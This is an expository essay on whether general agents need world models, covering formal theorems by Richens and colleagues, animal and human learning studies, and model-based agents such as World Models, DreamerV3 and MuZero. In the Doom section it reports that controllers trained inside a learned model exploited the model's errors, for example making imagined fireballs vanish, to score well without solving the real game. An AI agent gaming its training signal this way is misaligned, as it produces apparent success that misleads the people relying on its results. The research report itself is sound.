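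The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner tries to get over a raised doorsill and succeeds with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this figure offers the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left first, then try the sill ten times and get over it at most k times;
- turn right first, then try the sill ten times and get over it more than k times.

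The robot's first move commits it to one alternative. After that, it can't influence the count. It can always get back to the sill, because every state is reachable, and each attempt has the same chance of success. It therefore does best by choosing the likelier alternative at the start. The observer asks about each value of k in turn and notes only the first move.

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
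|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. The robot would switch at the same k for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow that range, so deeper goals give better estimates. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (reach the sill and try it, then get the specified result) and the first move adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51.

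A failure rate makes the observer's estimate less precise. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse alternative whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at k = 6 and k = 7 but not at k = 5 or k = 8. The robot could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

The observer recovers the whole transition rule by repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome. The algorithm needs no access to the agent's internals and works for any agent that meets the conditions. The agent does not have to be good at every goal up to depth n, because the proof uses only about n of them for each transition.

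### One-step agents, and agents that break the rules

Richens and colleagues also prove that long goals are essential. Their second theorem concerns an agent that cares only about the result of its next action and always chooses the best one. An observer cannot use this agent's policy to put any limits on an individual transition probability. The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effect. All choices are then equally good, so any pattern of choices fits a transition probability of 0.01 as well as one of 0.99. Similarly, when the robot looking for a cup in the first section opened the left cupboard first, it showed that it thought the cup was more likely to be there, but not how likely.

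The paper includes an experiment on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random movement, from 500 to 10,000 steps. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but a simplified version of the extraction algorithm still worked. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after 500 training steps to 0.034 after 10,000.

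For the best-trained agents, the error fell to 0.031 at depth 200 and then levelled off. These agents had seen each combination of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 samples gives an average error of about 0.03. The remaining error therefore probably came from the agents rather than the algorithm.

But each of these agents learned an explicit model from its random steps and planned with it, although the algorithm had access only to the resulting policy. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one anyway.

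### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version of their paper *General agents need world models* and changed "need" to "contain" in a later version. On the conference poster, Richens, Abel and colleagues concluded "No model-free path to AGI".

That conclusion is misleading if "model-free" has its usual meaning, because the theorem doesn't restrict how the agent is trained. It would apply even to a policy trained by trial and error alone, if the policy became competent enough. The paper calls the knowledge in such a policy an implicit world model. Richens and colleagues also argue that if an agent has to learn how the world works anyway, developers lose a key reason to avoid explicit models. This engineering argument is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because absorbing the knowledge into a policy could still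 be easier than training a good predictor.

The theorem also counts an agent as containing a model even if the agent predicts nothing. Suppose a programmer works out the right first move for each value of k and stores the answers in the vacuum cleaner as a list. The observer's questions would give the same estimate of 0.7, so the list contains the crossing probability in the theorem's sense. But the vacuum cleaner only looks up answers, and the observer's algorithm turns them into a probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, makes the same point about a related theorem, which leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. Richens and colleagues likewise say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

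So the theorem supports the weak version of the claim, that a general agent must carry information about how its world responds to actions. It also specifies which facts the agent must carry and how accurately, and a fair test of the weak version needs those details. It does not support the middle version, because the list would pass without simulating anything or having a separate part that predicts.

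### Whether capable agents meet the conditions

The most direct published criticism concerns the failure rate. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if goals can be arbitrarily deep, then for any failure-rate limit below 100%, an imperfect agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal.

Their proof covers only deterministic agents that see the current state and the goal but not the history. Such an agent can't keep track of which sub-goals it has completed, so it's not surprising that it does badly on long sequences. The proof leaves open whether an agent with memory could do better. The result counts against the idea that one can get an arbitrarily accurate model from an imperfect agent just by making the goals deeper, but it doesn't contradict the original theorem at a fixed depth.

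Lu and colleagues also point out that capable agents are uneven, and that their success often depends on a few critical steps. An agent that shops online has to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be wrong about most of the other buttons. A guarantee based on the goal the agent handles worst doesn't reflect this, because one badly understood transition can ruin the guarantee without affecting anything the agent is likely to do.

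They therefore check one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that isolate a transition, its behaviour can be used to estimate that transition's probability with a guaranteed limit on the error. In a test world with 20 states, this limit was 0.0067 at n = 100, compared with 0.0531 from the formula in Richens and colleagues' theorem. In a maze with 625 cells, the researchers put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had not. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. The check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so an auditor can use the check to find out what an agent knows, but not to learn new facts about the world from the agent.

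Another problem is that the goals in the original proof are really questions about probability. One such goal would be for a vacuum cleaner to get over a doorsill at most seven times in ten, which nobody would want. An agent could be excellent at housework and still have no idea how to answer such questions, just as most people wouldn't know how to bet on how many of their next 25 attempts at threading a needle would succeed. Ordinary goals reveal some of the same information. If the maintenance robot goes to find an engineer, it presumably thinks it is more likely to manage this than the repair. But an observer can work out the chance of a successful repair from that choice only if they already know the robot's chance of finding an engineer. The theorem's conclusion holds for agents that can handle the diagnostic goals. It is an open question whether everything that deserves to be called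 AGI could handle them, and on some definitions it may not.

### Fewer goals, randomised agents and hidden states

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) reduces the number of goals an agent has to master. The original diagnostic goals have very many alternatives, because a robot can succeed seven times out of ten in many different orders. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, in which the vacuum cleaner must either get over the sill r times in a row or fail s times in a row.

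If the true probability of success is 0.7, three successes in a row have a chance of 0.34 and a single failure has a chance of 0.30, so a perfect robot tries for the three successes. Four in a row have a chance of only 0.24, so it prefers a single failure to four successes. These two choices show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error now shrinks as log n / n, faster than the original 1/√n. For agents that sometimes fail, Cifuentes's proof requires δ to be below one half, though he thinks this limit is only a convenience.

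For agents that choose at random, the proof depends on the same limit, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide its first move always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes shows that below the limit, the probabilities can still be estimated from a randomising agent's choices, but less accurately. For 25 attempts with P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

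The result extends to partial observation, even if every state looks identical to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that this works because the best policy for the diagnostic goals can be to wander at random after the first move. The agent will eventually reach the sill, whether or not it notices. The goals still refer to the hidden states, so the agent needs to know the crossing probability to make its first move well. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about that world. Cifuentes also suspects that the result could fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

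This extension therefore reveals little about perception. Like the original theorem, it assumes a list of states, and someone has to express the goals in terms of that list. A robot with a camera has no such list. It has to work out from its images that there is a sill at all, and these proofs don't show how it could learn to do that or how much data it would need.

Nayebi gets closer to the problem by replacing hidden states with observations. An agent receives a history and a test, which consists of a sequence of actions and a possible observable result. It then bets on whether the actions will lead to that result. The theorems require only that the agent does well on average, and they allow it to randomise.

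One theorem concerns memory. Suppose a robot watches someone put a cup in one of two cupboards and close the door. Afterwards, the room looks the same whichever cupboard was used. If the chance of finding the cup behind the left door is 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after the other, a robot that remembers can win 90 per cent of its bets about that door. A robot whose memory is the same after both histories wins only half, which is 44 per cent below the best possible, and no betting strategy can close the gap. An agent that loses very little on such tests must therefore have a memory that tells the histories apart. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one gives a reason why perception has to keep a record of the past, but only for the distinctions that the tests depend on.

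Even perfect betting may not reveal the agent's full estimate of the state, because a simple bet shows only whether the agent thinks a result is more likely than not. Nayebi proves that an observer can recover the probability the agent assigns by offering it a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and varying those odds.

### What changes when the surroundings change

An earlier theorem, published by Richens and Everitt in 2024, concerns agents that cope with changes to their environment rather than new goals in a fixed one. According to the summary in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), an agent that does nearly as well as possible across a family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which things affect which others.

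Richens and colleagues argue that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose an oven's temperature and its indicator lamp change in the same time step. The transition probabilities show that they change together, but not which controls the other. A robot can cook any dish in that kitchen using those probabilities alone. But if someone disconnects the lamp, the robot needs to know that the heat controls the lamp, or it may wait forever for a signal that the oven is hot.

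Nayebi proves that the transition probabilities also leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can approach the doorsill from the left or the right, and each approach works 70 per cent of the time. It tries the left and fails. The right would probably have worked if each approach has its own unrelated difficulties, but not if the failures happen when a rug bunches up in front of the sill. Both explanations give the same transition probabilities, so an agent could achieve every diagnostic goal as well as possible without knowing whether the right would have worked.

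In all of these proofs, the observer must also know the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* points out that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from its behaviour without further assumptions. For example, a robot that heads for the left cupboard may want the cup and think it is there, or it may want to avoid the cup and think it is in the right one.

### How much a model can leave out

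An agent with one goal can succeed with very little knowledge of its world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a given reward contains n log m bits of information about the world, where n here is the number of states and m the number of actions. For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, that is about 46 bits. A full transition rule for the same world consists of 100 lists of probabilities, one for each combination of state and action.

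Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a precise account of what a model can omit in 2020, which they called value equivalence. A planner often uses a model only to work out how good the next state is likely to be. Two models are equivalent for that purpose if they predict the same immediate reward and the same expected value of the next state:

Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here v(s′) is the value of state s′, and the sums run over all possible next states. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and their values are 10 and 0. A model that predicts state C every time, whose value is 5, is always wrong about the next state. But the expected value is 5 under both the model and the true dynamics, so a planner would make the same choice with either.

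The false model stops working when the goal changes. If A and B are now worthless and C is still worth 5, the planner will expect a reward that never comes. Grimm and colleagues show that fewer models remain equivalent as one considers more policies and more ways of assigning value, until only an exact model of the environment is left. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' theorem, although that theorem starts from an agent's behavior and Grimm and colleagues start from the model. A specialist can succeed with a model that is wrong about almost everything, but an agent needs a more accurate model as its goals become more varied.

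Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that models only its affordances, the actions that would have their intended effect in the current state. For example, a partial model can leave out a robot hand's grasping action when the block is across the room, out of reach. The paper, co-authored by Richens, proves that an agent that plans well with its afforded actions must encode a model of their effects.

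This theorem allows the agent to fail completely on some tasks. If an agent is optimal on at least 99 per cent of tasks up to depth 51, and its failures on different tasks are independent, the chance that an extracted probability is wrong by more than 0.12 is at most about 2 per cent. That partly answers the objection that no real agent succeeds uniformly.

A partial model can also make planning take much less computation. If a robot has 20 possible actions and the only solution is one sequence of four, blind search needs about 20⁴ = 160,000 attempts. If only five actions are worth considering, it needs about 625. But if the model leaves out an action that the task requires, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues address this by occasionally trying the excluded actions. For a sequence of four, their method needs at most about 30 times as many attempts as the best way of dividing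 the search between included and excluded actions. In this example, that would still be fewer than 19,000 attempts.

An experiment tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the effects of actions, and in one condition it also listed the possible actions. With three blocks, the planner that used the list found a reward after 2.75 simulated searches on average and finished the task in five steps. The planner without the list found no reward in four searches and had not finished after ten steps. With seven blocks, the planner with the list scored 0.21 and the one without it scored −0.84, but results with the list varied widely, and each condition had only four runs. Both planners consulted a separate predictor, so the comparison shows that a narrower predictor can be more useful than a broader one. The experiment did not compare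 either planner with an agent that had no separate predictor.

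## Evidence from animals and people

The theorems do not establish whether an agent that has knowledge of its world ever uses it to decide how to act. Psychologists have studied this question in rats and people since the 1920s. Researchers such as LeCun, who compares machines unfavourably with animals and children, rely on their findings.

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) divided reasoning into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into the world, for instance by building a bridge to a design. Machines can do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations as the tides do, so it could predict the water level at a given place. Craik defined a model as any physical system that works in the same way as the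 process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time.

Craik proposed that an animal or person has a "small-scale model" in its head of its surroundings and possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives without suffering the consequences of the bad ones. In the terms of the first section, this is a forward model, whereas a tide predictor is a passive predictor because nobody can change the tide. Craik offered his proposal as a hypothesis and admitted that the evidence from anatomy and electrical recordings was scanty.

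### Rats that learned a maze without food

Better evidence already existed from behaviour. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment with three groups of hungry rats in a maze. Swinging doors and curtains stopped the rats from seeing past the next junction. The first group found food at the end of every run and the second group never did. The third group found none on its first ten runs, then found food on the eleventh and every later run. Carroll's *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching text, gives the average number of wrong turns:

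| Run | Always fed | Fed from run 11 | Never fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 11 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

The third group could not know about the food until the end of run 11, so it did no better on that run than the unfed rats. On run 12, it did as well as the rats that had already been fed eleven times.

The leading theory at the time was that reward gradually strengthens whichever responses precede it. On that theory, the third group should have started improving on run 12 at about the pace of a beginner. If a rat could avoid the dead ends after a single reward, just by remembering its last turn at each junction, the always-fed rats would have reached the same score after their first run. They took about ten more runs, so the third group must have learned something on its unrewarded runs. Tolman called this latent learning, and held that the rats had formed a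 "cognitive map" that they had no reason to use until there was food.

The result fits a cognitive map well but does not prove that the rats had one. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised the persistent claims that these experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement and that only a cognitive map can explain the results. In the table, even the rats that never found food cut their wrong turns from 30 to 16, so something other than food may have been rewarding them, perhaps getting out of the maze. The unrewarded runs could also have made the rats calmer and more used to the doors, so that they learned faster once food appeared.

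Latent learning has replicated fairly well. Several laboratories found it before and after 1930. Two attempts in the 1940s failed, possibly because the experimenters used dry food instead of wet mash. The finding supports the weak version of the claim, at least for rats, because they learned about their surroundings before they had a goal that required this information. It also gives some support to the idea that they stored the information separately from their habits, because their behaviour barely showed it for ten days.

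### The shortcut experiment

A rat with a map, which knows where places are and not just which turn follows which, should also be able to take a shortcut it has never used. Tolman and two colleagues tested this in 1946 with the sunburst maze. They trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked the path and opened a fan of new ones. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took the one that led almost straight to where the food had been, and nine took the next most popular one.

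*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) covers the original study and every published replication, a total of 13 studies containing 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. Subjects took the shortcut more often than expected by chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent, they preferred paths next to the one they had trained on, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. Even the successes were weak. One involved four blind rats, and another failed when the experimenter repeated it later in the same study. The people who took the shortcut relied largely on a visual cue.

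The original experiment also had some odd features. A lamp stood behind the food, and a rat could explore for minutes before the experimenters recorded a choice. Duvelle and Grieves don't think such details fully explain the difference from later results, but they conclude that the study alone is poor evidence for maps.

These failures don't undermine latent learning, because a rat could do everything in the 1930 experiment by knowing which junction leads to which. That knowledge is a transition rule, which is enough to plan a route through familiar places. The sunburst results suggest that rats' knowledge of space is often less complete than the word "map" implies. There is also some dispute about what Tolman meant by the word. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that psychologists and philosophers distort his best-known article on the subject by reading it as an early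 work of the cognitive psychology that came later.

### Habit and foresight in the same person

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which habit and foresight lead to different choices. On each trial, a person picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and a green one otherwise, while B does the reverse. On that screen, the person picks again and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so people do better if they keep learning.

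Suppose someone picks A, lands on the green screen against the odds, and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A ended in a reward. A person who uses a model of the task reasons that green is now more attractive and that B is the better way to get there. If the win raises the value of the green screen by 0.1, B's value rises by 0.07 and A's by only 0.03. The two strategies therefore respond differently to rare transitions:

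| After picking A | Habit favours | Model favours |
|---|---|---|
| Blue screen (common), win | A | A |
| Blue screen (common), no win | B | B |
| Green screen (rare), win | A | B |
| Green screen (rare), no win | B | A |

Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and as a group they showed both the effect of reward alone and the effect that requires knowledge of the transitions. The first effect was clear in 14 people, the second in 10, and both in 7. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based.

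That 39 per cent does not measure how well people can plan. As *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out, the original task gave people no real incentive to use a model, and later versions rewarded it more. The choices also don't prove that anyone was looking ahead, because a person following the rule "after a win on green, pick B" would produce the same pattern without predicting anything. That rule would still depend on B usually leading to green, so the experiment is better evidence for the weak claim than for the middle one, which requires the agent to consult a predictor.

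Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' ventral striatum, a brain region that responds when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. Its signal reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, although the standard theory was that its expectations came from habit learning alone. People whose choices were more model-based also had a more model-based signal. The researchers took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner. Two separate learners could still feed the same region, since this kind of scan can't show where the parts of a signal came from, but the result is a reason not to assume that the brain separates the two kinds of learning as neatly as engineers do.

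### Replay in the hippocampus

If animals consult a model, it should be possible to observe them doing so. In a rat, the most likely place to find this is the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Many of its cells fire only when the rat is in a particular spot. When the rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in quick succession, as though the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this replay, or preplay if the rat has not yet taken that path.

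Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported in 2013 that when rats were about to head for a known goal in an open arena, their place cells fired in sequences that tended to run from the rat's current position to the goal. The sequences predicted the path the rat took next, even when it had never travelled from that starting point to that goal. This looks very much like the process Craik described, in which an animal tries out actions internally before taking them.

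In a later study, published in 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues found contrary evidence in rats running a maze where the rewarded location kept changing, so that the animals had to remember what had worked. Before a choice, replay favoured places where the rat had previously found a reward and places it had not visited for some time, and it did not match the choice that followed. The researchers concluded that replay helped to store memories and did not directly guide the next move.

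The tasks differed, so both results may be right. Rehearsing old experiences could keep a rat's model accurate even if the rat doesn't use it when choosing. Both studies are correlational. To show that a rat needs replay to plan, experimenters would have to disrupt particular replay sequences and find that the rat could no longer reach new goals but kept its old habits. That would be the animal equivalent of corrupting a robot's predictor, the test of the middle claim described in the first section.

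### The kittens in the carousel

Under the strong claim, general intelligence requires learning through action as well as perception. The most famous support for this comes from an experiment on kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported on ten pairs they had reared in the dark. For a few hours a day they put each pair in a lighted drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other sat in a small gondola, which bars moved in step with the first kitten, so that both saw much the same thing.

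Unlike the carried kittens, the kittens that walked developed normal visually guided behaviour. They stretched out their paws as a surface approached, blinked at a looming object, and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a drop. Seeing moving images was evidently not enough to develop this behaviour, and the obvious explanation is that a kitten has to see what its own movements do.

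But ten pairs is a small sample, and the carried kittens differed from the walkers in more than one way. They could still move their legs inside the gondola, but those movements had no consistent effect on what they saw. They may have learned that sight was useless for guiding movement, rather than failed to learn that it was useful. They also had less reason to pay attention. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that dark-reared kittens could learn to judge depth while held still if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars. The carried kittens' deficits also disappeared after about two days of moving freely in the light.

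In a later progress report, Hein wrote that a kitten can't learn to guide its paw by sight until it can guide its walking by sight. He suggested that eye movements might provide an innate link between vision and movement.

The experiment supports a narrow form of the strong claim, that kittens normally need to move themselves in order to learn to steer by sight. It does not show that a carried kitten knows nothing about objects or what they will do, because every test required a physical response. It is a reasonable argument for giving a robot practice with its own arm, but much weaker evidence that a machine can't learn physics from video.

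### Growing up without sight, or with little movement

If general intelligence depended on normal vision or on handling objects, people who grow up without them should reason badly. In 1981, Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke published a study of a two-and-a-half-year-old girl who had been blind from birth. They led her from one landmark to each of several others, then asked her to go directly between two of those others, a route she had never taken. She could find the way, as could blindfolded sighted children and adults. She had to work out the new direction from the distances and angles she had walked, an inference of the kind that most sunburst experiments failed to find. The study covered only one child. It shows that such reasoning does not require vision, but because she had explored the room on foot, it does not show that movement is also unnecessary.

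In a 2009 experiment, Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe had adults blind from birth listen to stories, including some in which a character believed something because of what the character had seen. The blind adults reasoned about these beliefs much as sighted people did, using the same brain regions. They must have learned how seeing leads people to believe things by some means other than sight, and conversation is an obvious candidate.

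The most useful evidence on movement comes from spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, often from infancy. Arnold von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 patients aged 6 to 18 with puzzles that require finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Their average IQ was about 110, compared with 107 for their unaffected siblings and 104 for a group of healthy children. Some patients had milder forms and had learned to walk, so the average isn't limited to children who had hardly moved. The puzzles are also a poor test of whether a child can predict what happens when someone tips a full jug. But if abstract reasoning depended on a normal amount of physical practice, this group should have scored below its siblings.

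These studies count against any version of the strong claim that requires sight or ordinary physical skill. They can't refute the version that requires some sensing and some action, because everyone studied had both. A child who can't lift a cup can still look at it, ask someone to push it and watch what happens. That is agency by the definition used here, and it gives the child the same kind of evidence as pushing the cup would.

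No study of people or animals can settle what a machine needs. Rats, kittens and humans all seem to use something like a model, but they inherited their brains from a common ancestor, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. They also start life with whatever their species has evolved, which may be why a child needs so little practice. The findings show that combining perception, prediction and action is one way to be intelligent, and Craik himself allowed that "it may be that a mind does not function only in this way".

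## Experiments with agents that practise inside a learned model

Artificial agents offer a more direct test than rats of whether a separate world model helps, because disrupting predictions without harming anything else is hard in a rat's brain and much easier in a machine. An agent can use a world model to plan whenever it has to act or, as Zhu notes, to train a policy beforehand on simulated experience.

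The idea of practising in a model goes back to at least 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller that learns with the help of a recurrent network. The network carries a memory from step to step and predicts the controller's surroundings. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from about the same time, learned from both real steps and steps that its model simulated. Images were a major obstacle, because even a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task.

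### A controller trained in a dreamed game

In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber published *World Models* (a different paper from the survey of the same name cited earlier), which describes an agent with three parts. A compressor turns each video frame into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. A recurrent predictor takes that list, the agent's action and its own memory, and outputs a probability distribution for the next list. A controller computes the agent's action from weighted sums of the numbers in the current list and the predictor's memory. For a car-racing game, the compressor had 4.3 million adjustable parameters, the predictor 420,000 and the controller 867.

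The compressor and predictor learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving. Only the controller learned from the score, through an evolutionary method that tests many variants and moves towards the better ones.

An agent solves the game if it averages at least 900 points over 100 tracks. A controller that received only the compressed frame averaged 632 and missed sharp corners. An extra layer raised its average to 788. The full agent averaged 906, compared with 838 for the best earlier entry on the leaderboard. The controller learned in the real game and never ran the predictor forward, so the gain came from what the predictor kept in its memory. But the weaker controllers had no memory at all, so a memory trained in some way other than prediction might have helped as much.

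A second experiment did use the predictor for practice, in a scenario from the shooting game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. An average survival of 750 time steps counts as success. The predictor also learned to forecast the player's death, so it could replace the game. A controller trained entirely on these predictions survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game.

Earlier controllers had learned to move in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had access to the predictor's memory, which is like giving a player access to the internal workings of the game engine. That made it easy to find situations in which the predictor was wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also recounts the episode.

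To fix this, they made the predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. If the predictor gives a monster a 20 per cent chance of firing, the imagined monster fires 20 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, about once in a million draws at 0.1, and about 26 per cent of the time at 1.3.

| Temperature in practice | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
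|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player moving at random survives for 210 steps, so the two controllers that did best in the model were no better than random play in the real game. Too much randomness in the model also hurt, because the model's version of the game became too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best level of randomness by testing controllers in the real game, so practice in the model reduced the need for real experience but did not remove it.

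### Guessing before seeing, and correcting afterwards

Random play was enough to train a predictor for these two games, but it would not be enough for a harder game, where an agent moving at random never reaches the later stages. The Dreamer agents, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn their model from their own play as they improve. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, and was published in Nature in 2025.

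DreamerV3's world model is a recurrent state-space model. It has a memory m and a latent state z, and at each time step it goes through three stages:

1. It updates the memory from the previous memory, latent state and action: mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. It guesses the new latent state from the memory alone: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | mₜ).
3. The new image oₜ arrives, and an encoder uses it to produce a corrected latent state: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | mₜ, oₜ).

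The sign ~ means that the model draws a value at random from the distribution. The agent in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor updated its belief in the same order, first accounting for its move and then for what it saw. It calculated its belief from known probabilities, whereas Dreamer's networks must learn both stages from data.

The memory update is deterministic, which helps the model retain facts. Suppose a robot has seen someone put a cup in the left cupboard. If the model resampled this fact at every step and kept it 99 per cent of the time, the fact would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps. The latent state, however, is random, because the future is often uncertain. If a monster might go left or right, a model that could make only one prediction would tend to place it in the middle.

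Training minimises a total loss, a measure of error with three parts:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction loss, L_pred, is high when the model cannot use its memory and latent state to accurately rebuild the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss, L_dyn, pulls the guess towards the corrected latent state. The representation loss, L_rep, pulls the corrected latent state towards the guess, which makes latent states easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn, so training moves the guess more than the corrected latent state.

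The dynamics and representation losses both measure the gap between the guess p and the correction q as Σ q ln(q/p), summed over the possible latent states. Suppose the latent state records only which of two cupboards holds the cup. If the probability of the left cupboard is 0.6 in the guess and 0.92 in the correction, the gap is 0.26. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.99, the gap is 2.2. Dreamer ignores gaps below 1, so it would learn from the second gap but not the first. This threshold, together with the need to rebuild the image, discourages the encoder from making its output predictable by throwing information away.

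To practise, the agent starts from moments it has experienced and generates rollouts of 16 steps. No images arrive during a rollout, so the model uses each uncorrected prediction as input to the next step. A network called the actor chooses the actions, and another called the critic estimates the rewards still to come. If a rollout brings more reward than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to choose those actions again.

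The critic matters a great deal because the rollouts are short. Dreamer discounts rewards by 0.3 per cent for each step of delay. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, the first 16 steps would contribute only about 5 per cent of the total, and the critic would have to estimate the rest.

DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead when it plays the real game. Its actor chooses each action using the memory and the corrected latent state, so after training, engineers could delete the parts that predict the next state and rewards without changing how the agent plays. The agent would still need its encoder and memory, which were shaped by learning to predict. The middle claim, that a general agent must consult a separate predictor, therefore fits DreamerV3 only during training.

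### One recipe for many tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. With the same settings throughout, it beat algorithms that specialists had tuned for particular domains, and it did much better than PPO, a widely used model-free method. The learning algorithm carries over from task to task, but the researchers train a new agent for each one. The results therefore show that learned models are useful for many kinds of problem, but not that any one agent is general.

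The best-known result is in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a randomly generated world and build things from what they find. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and dig deep underground. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to get a diamond without human demonstrations or a hand-made series of lessons, although it was given rewards for milestones along the way. The other algorithms in the comparison got as far as making an iron pickaxe.

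DreamerV3 needed about 1,400 hours of play to find diamonds in Minecraft. VPT, an OpenAI agent with no world model, had found them earlier, but only after learning from 270,000 hours of web video and then practising for 194,000 hours. These figures overstate DreamerV3's advantage, because it received a list of the items it was carrying and could make a tool with a single command, while VPT saw only the screen and had to drag items with a mouse.

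Needing less practice is most valuable for robots, because practice in the real world can't be sped up. In the 2022 study *DayDreamer*, Philipp Wu and colleagues used Dreamer to train a four-legged robot without a simulator. Within an hour, the robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk.

### Whether the benefit comes from planning

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model that predicts only the reward for each imagined action, the value of the resulting situation and a policy, meaning the moves that look promising there. The model doesn't learn to rebuild images. Before acting, MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, then trains its policy to match the outcome of the search. As the 2026 survey *World Models* notes, MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to the rules. In Go, chess and shogi it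 matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules.

A model trained in this way can ignore everything irrelevant to winning, but it may be of little use once the goal changes, as the work on value equivalence described earlier would predict. It also relies heavily on the task for its training signal. Dreamer, by contrast, can learn from every frame, even if no reward arrives for an hour. When Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV3's training signal, they found that the agent depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations and much less on predicting rewards and values.

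MuZero's results also show that the usefulness of looking ahead depends on the task. In Go, increasing its search time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move improved its strength by more than 1,000 Elo points. With a gap of that size, the weaker player would expect to win about one game in 300. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the trained policy played well with no search at all because it had already learned most of what search could add.

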